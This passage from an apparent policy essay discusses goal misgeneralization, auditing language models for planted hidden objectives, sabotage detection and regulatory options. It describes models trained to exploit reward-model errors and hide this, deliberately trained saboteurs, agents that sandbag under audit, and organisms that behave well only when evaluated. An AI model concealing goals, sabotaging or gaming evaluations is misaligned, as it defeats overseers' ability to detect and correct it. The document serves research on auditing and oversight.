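Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with two scoring rules. *U* is the one the developers use in training, and *U′* represents another goal that the system might learn. Let *S* be the set of conditions available in training, and let Opt<sub>*U*</sub>(σ) be the set of best ways to act under condition σ if *U* keeps the score. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* if

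Opt<sub>*U*</sub>(σ) = Opt<sub>*U′*</sub>(σ) for every σ in *S*

In training, the same ways of acting are best by both *U* and *U′*. *U′* *substantially diverges* from *U* if, in some condition, every way of acting that is best by *U′* is very bad by *U*. The definition doesn't set a threshold for "very bad".

One lemma concerns training that may produce any agent that acts optimally in the training conditions. If those conditions are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, the resulting agent's goal may misgeneralize.

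The proof can be illustrated with a hypothetical version of the railway's software that predicts the engineer's verdict perfectly in two environments. In the first, she can see every fault. In the second, 90 of every 100 programs contain a fault too subtle for her to see. *U* gives a point for the true label, and *U′* gives a point for the label she would choose.

| Points per 100 programs for software that predicts the engineer | Faults she can see | Mostly faults she misses |
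|---|---|---|
| By the true labels (*U*) | 100 | 10 |
| By the engineer's labels (*U′*) | 100 | 100 |

In the first environment, the software gets full marks under either rule, so training there gives no reason to reject it. In the second, it predicts the engineer as well as before but passes 90 faulty programs. The general proof likewise starts with an agent that is perfect at the wrong goal in every environment, then shows that training gives no reason to reject it.

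The lemma doesn't show how often this happens. It assumes that training doesn't favour any one agent over others that do equally well, whereas real training has an inductive bias, which might favour the right goal or the wrong one. It also assumes perfect agents and exact agreement between the goals. A single training program with a subtle fault and a correct label would remove the ambiguity, though training that stops just short of perfect performance could still produce the wrong goal.

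The lemma also does not show that testing is useless, since a test with subtle faults would expose the software at once. But the argument still applies if *S* includes the tests, because some other wrong goal may agree with the intended one in every training example and every test, and differ elsewhere. A clean record therefore never proves that a system has the right goal. Passing every load test does not prove that a bridge is sound either, but engineers have a good theory of what happens between two tested loads, and they have no comparable theory for trained systems.

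The problem is worse if the assessor has the engineer's blind spots. If the engineer marked the results in the second environment, the software that predicts her verdict would get 100 points. Software that found every fault would get 10, because she would count its 90 correct warnings as mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the software can learn to predict, any fully capable software will predict her verdict instead of reporting what it believes. This results from a faulty reward, so it isn't goal misgeneralization. They also prove that if she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, indifferent training may still produce software that predicts her verdict. The railway can avoid relying on her judgement by having someone insert subtle faults and keep a list of them. This is harder when nobody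 knows the right answer, as with a long piece of original research.

### How better skills can make things worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that improving a system's general ability can make a wrong goal more harmful. They consider a system that plans with two learned models. The transition model, *p*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The reward model, *p*(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>), predicts how much reward a state brings. The system simulates the results of several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

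Suppose the railway uses such a system to run its trains. The system should get passengers to their stations on time, but its reward model has learned to give high scores to trains that reach the end of the line on time. In training, every train had to stop at every station, so a train that reached the end of the line on time had usually got its passengers to their stations on time too. Then the railway lets the system skip stops during delays. If the system has a poor transition model, it seldom skips a stop because it can't tell how much time that would save. A better transition model lets it work out which stops to skip, so it leaves more passengers on the platform.

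If *p* is the chance that a plan works and *v* is the real value of its result to passengers, the plan's expected value is *p* × *v*, ignoring what happens if it fails. Better predictions raise *p*, which lowers the expected value when *v* is negative.

Ngo and colleagues present this as a possibility and give no experiment for it. The sphere-following agent fits their argument, since it lost more points the faster it followed a bad partner. But better predictions can also help, as when the tree-chopping agent did less damage once it had learned that the forest could run out. More ability helps when a system fails to foresee consequences it would count as bad, but does harm when the system counts the wrong consequences as good.

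This objection is serious against a robustness duty that measures only skill, because a provider could comply by improving the transition model. It is much weaker against rules on behaviour in general, because a regulator who counted passengers left on platforms would see the harm grow.

Ngo and colleagues make a different argument, which applies to any rule on behaviour. When developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, a system may learn to behave well or may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and supervisors may be unable to tell which. As an early example, they cite simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. A strict rule could therefore make the results of official tests less reliable if providers respond by training their systems against those tests.

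### Audits of models with a planted objective

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to detect a wrong goal by deliberately training a model to have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

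The hidden objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented these errors and also trained the model not to admit to exploiting them. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which used a public copy of the model, reports that the copy never confessed in a simple baseline test and that outside reviewers can't detect the invented biases from the model's outputs alone. The second claim is plausible, because a biased answer can look ordinary to someone who doesn't know what the reward model favoured.

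The same people can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to do the auditing. The agent could chat with the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent examined a model's internal activity and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then tested the model and confirmed this.

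A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the right answer. Anthropic found that searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to success. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agent, which might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

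Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

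Tools for looking inside the models did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered success by three to four percentage points on average. Models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training were the hardest to audit, with the agent succeeding 22.2% of the time on average.

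This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that looking inside the model was key. One reason may be that the agent in *AuditBench* couldn't search the training data. It also made poor use of the evidence it had, so the low scores partly reflect its lack of skill. For example, when it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

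Another exercise relied on behaviour and succeeded. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher had two hours to judge whether each of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. He used about 2,100 transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds probing conversations with a model. He classified all five correctly, which someone guessing would do about 3% of the time.

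The automated report alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts of the other two contained clear sabotage, but the average scores didn't reveal it because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so a more secretive model might have passed.

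### Planted goals and natural ones

A planted goal is useful because the organisers know what it is and can tell whether an auditor has found it. But unlike a misgeneralized goal, it is intended by the trainers.

Planted goals may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, while a goal that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. Auditors in these exercises also have a good idea that there is something to find, unlike auditors in a real audit. Every model has oddities, and Treutlein's auditor gave even the harmless models some chance of being saboteurs because they showed signs of misbehaviour.

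In another respect, planted goals may be harder to find than natural ones. Many of these models were trained to conceal their goals, while the CoinRun agent openly ran past the coin. The railway's software wouldn't hide its mistake either. The mistake would go unnoticed only because nobody had tested the software on a subtle fault. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often an audit would find a natural wrong goal, but they are better evidence about which methods to use.

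### Three policy options

Behaviour is the right basis for deciding whether a provider has broken the law, because behaviour is what harms people. But to prevent harm, a regulator must predict behaviour in untested situations, and a clean record is weak evidence for such predictions. Rules on behaviour are enough only if they also require better evidence. The table compares three ways to get it, with rough cost estimates based on the work involved.

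| Option | Cost | Evidence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguating tests under existing robustness duties | Low, mostly staff time | Strong for any proxy that somebody thinks to test | High, through standards and guidance |
| Auditor access to weights and training data | High, because of expert labour and security | Mixed for tools that look inside, better for searching training data | Moderate, because it needs skilled auditors and protection for secrets |
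| A separate duty on model propensities | Medium, and higher if people read many transcripts | Promising for overt misbehaviour, weak for concealed misbehaviour | Moderate, because tests exist but agreed thresholds don't |

If a regulator could adopt only one measure, the best choice would be to require disambiguating tests. They cost little and don't require anyone to settle what a goal is. Under this rule, the railway's provider would have to show that its software finds faults that the engineer misses.

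Tests can reveal a wrong goal, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but the lemma implies that no list of tests can rule out every wrong goal. A provider may also miss the proxy that matters, so a regulator could have an outsider choose some of the tests.

Auditor access could help find proxies that nobody has listed. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failing to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

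Critics can reply that access is expensive, exposes trade secrets and personal data, and may achieve little, because the tools for looking inside did poorly in *AuditBench*. This is a good argument against relying on those tools, but auditors can use access in other ways. They can use the weights to tune a copy of the system and find out whether it already had the skill for the intended task, and they can search the training data for features that always occurred together. At the railway, they would discover that one engineer had labelled every program and that all the faults were of kinds she recognised, so they would know what to test next. For this purpose, the training data may be more useful than the weights, and auditors could examine both on the provider's computers to limit the risk of leaks.

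A separate duty on propensities would require providers to measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. The duty could start from the Code's list of propensities. Such testing is already practical. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that its testing tool drew out behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight when run on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions.

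The main difficulty is that the result depends on the scenarios. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of Petri's standard tests, it spotted models that agreed with users' mistakes more often, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But it found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts instead of 60, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Official scenarios could narrow everyone's attention in the same way, and companies might train their models to pass them.

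A regulator could reduce both problems by changing the scenarios regularly and keeping some of them secret. It could also start by requiring providers to report how often and under what conditions each behaviour occurred, without setting a limit. Someone should read the worst transcripts as well as the averages, since Treutlein's auditor caught two of the three saboteurs by doing so. Such a duty makes most sense for general-purpose models and agents. The railway's software only labels programs, so testing its labels would cover nearly everything it can do.
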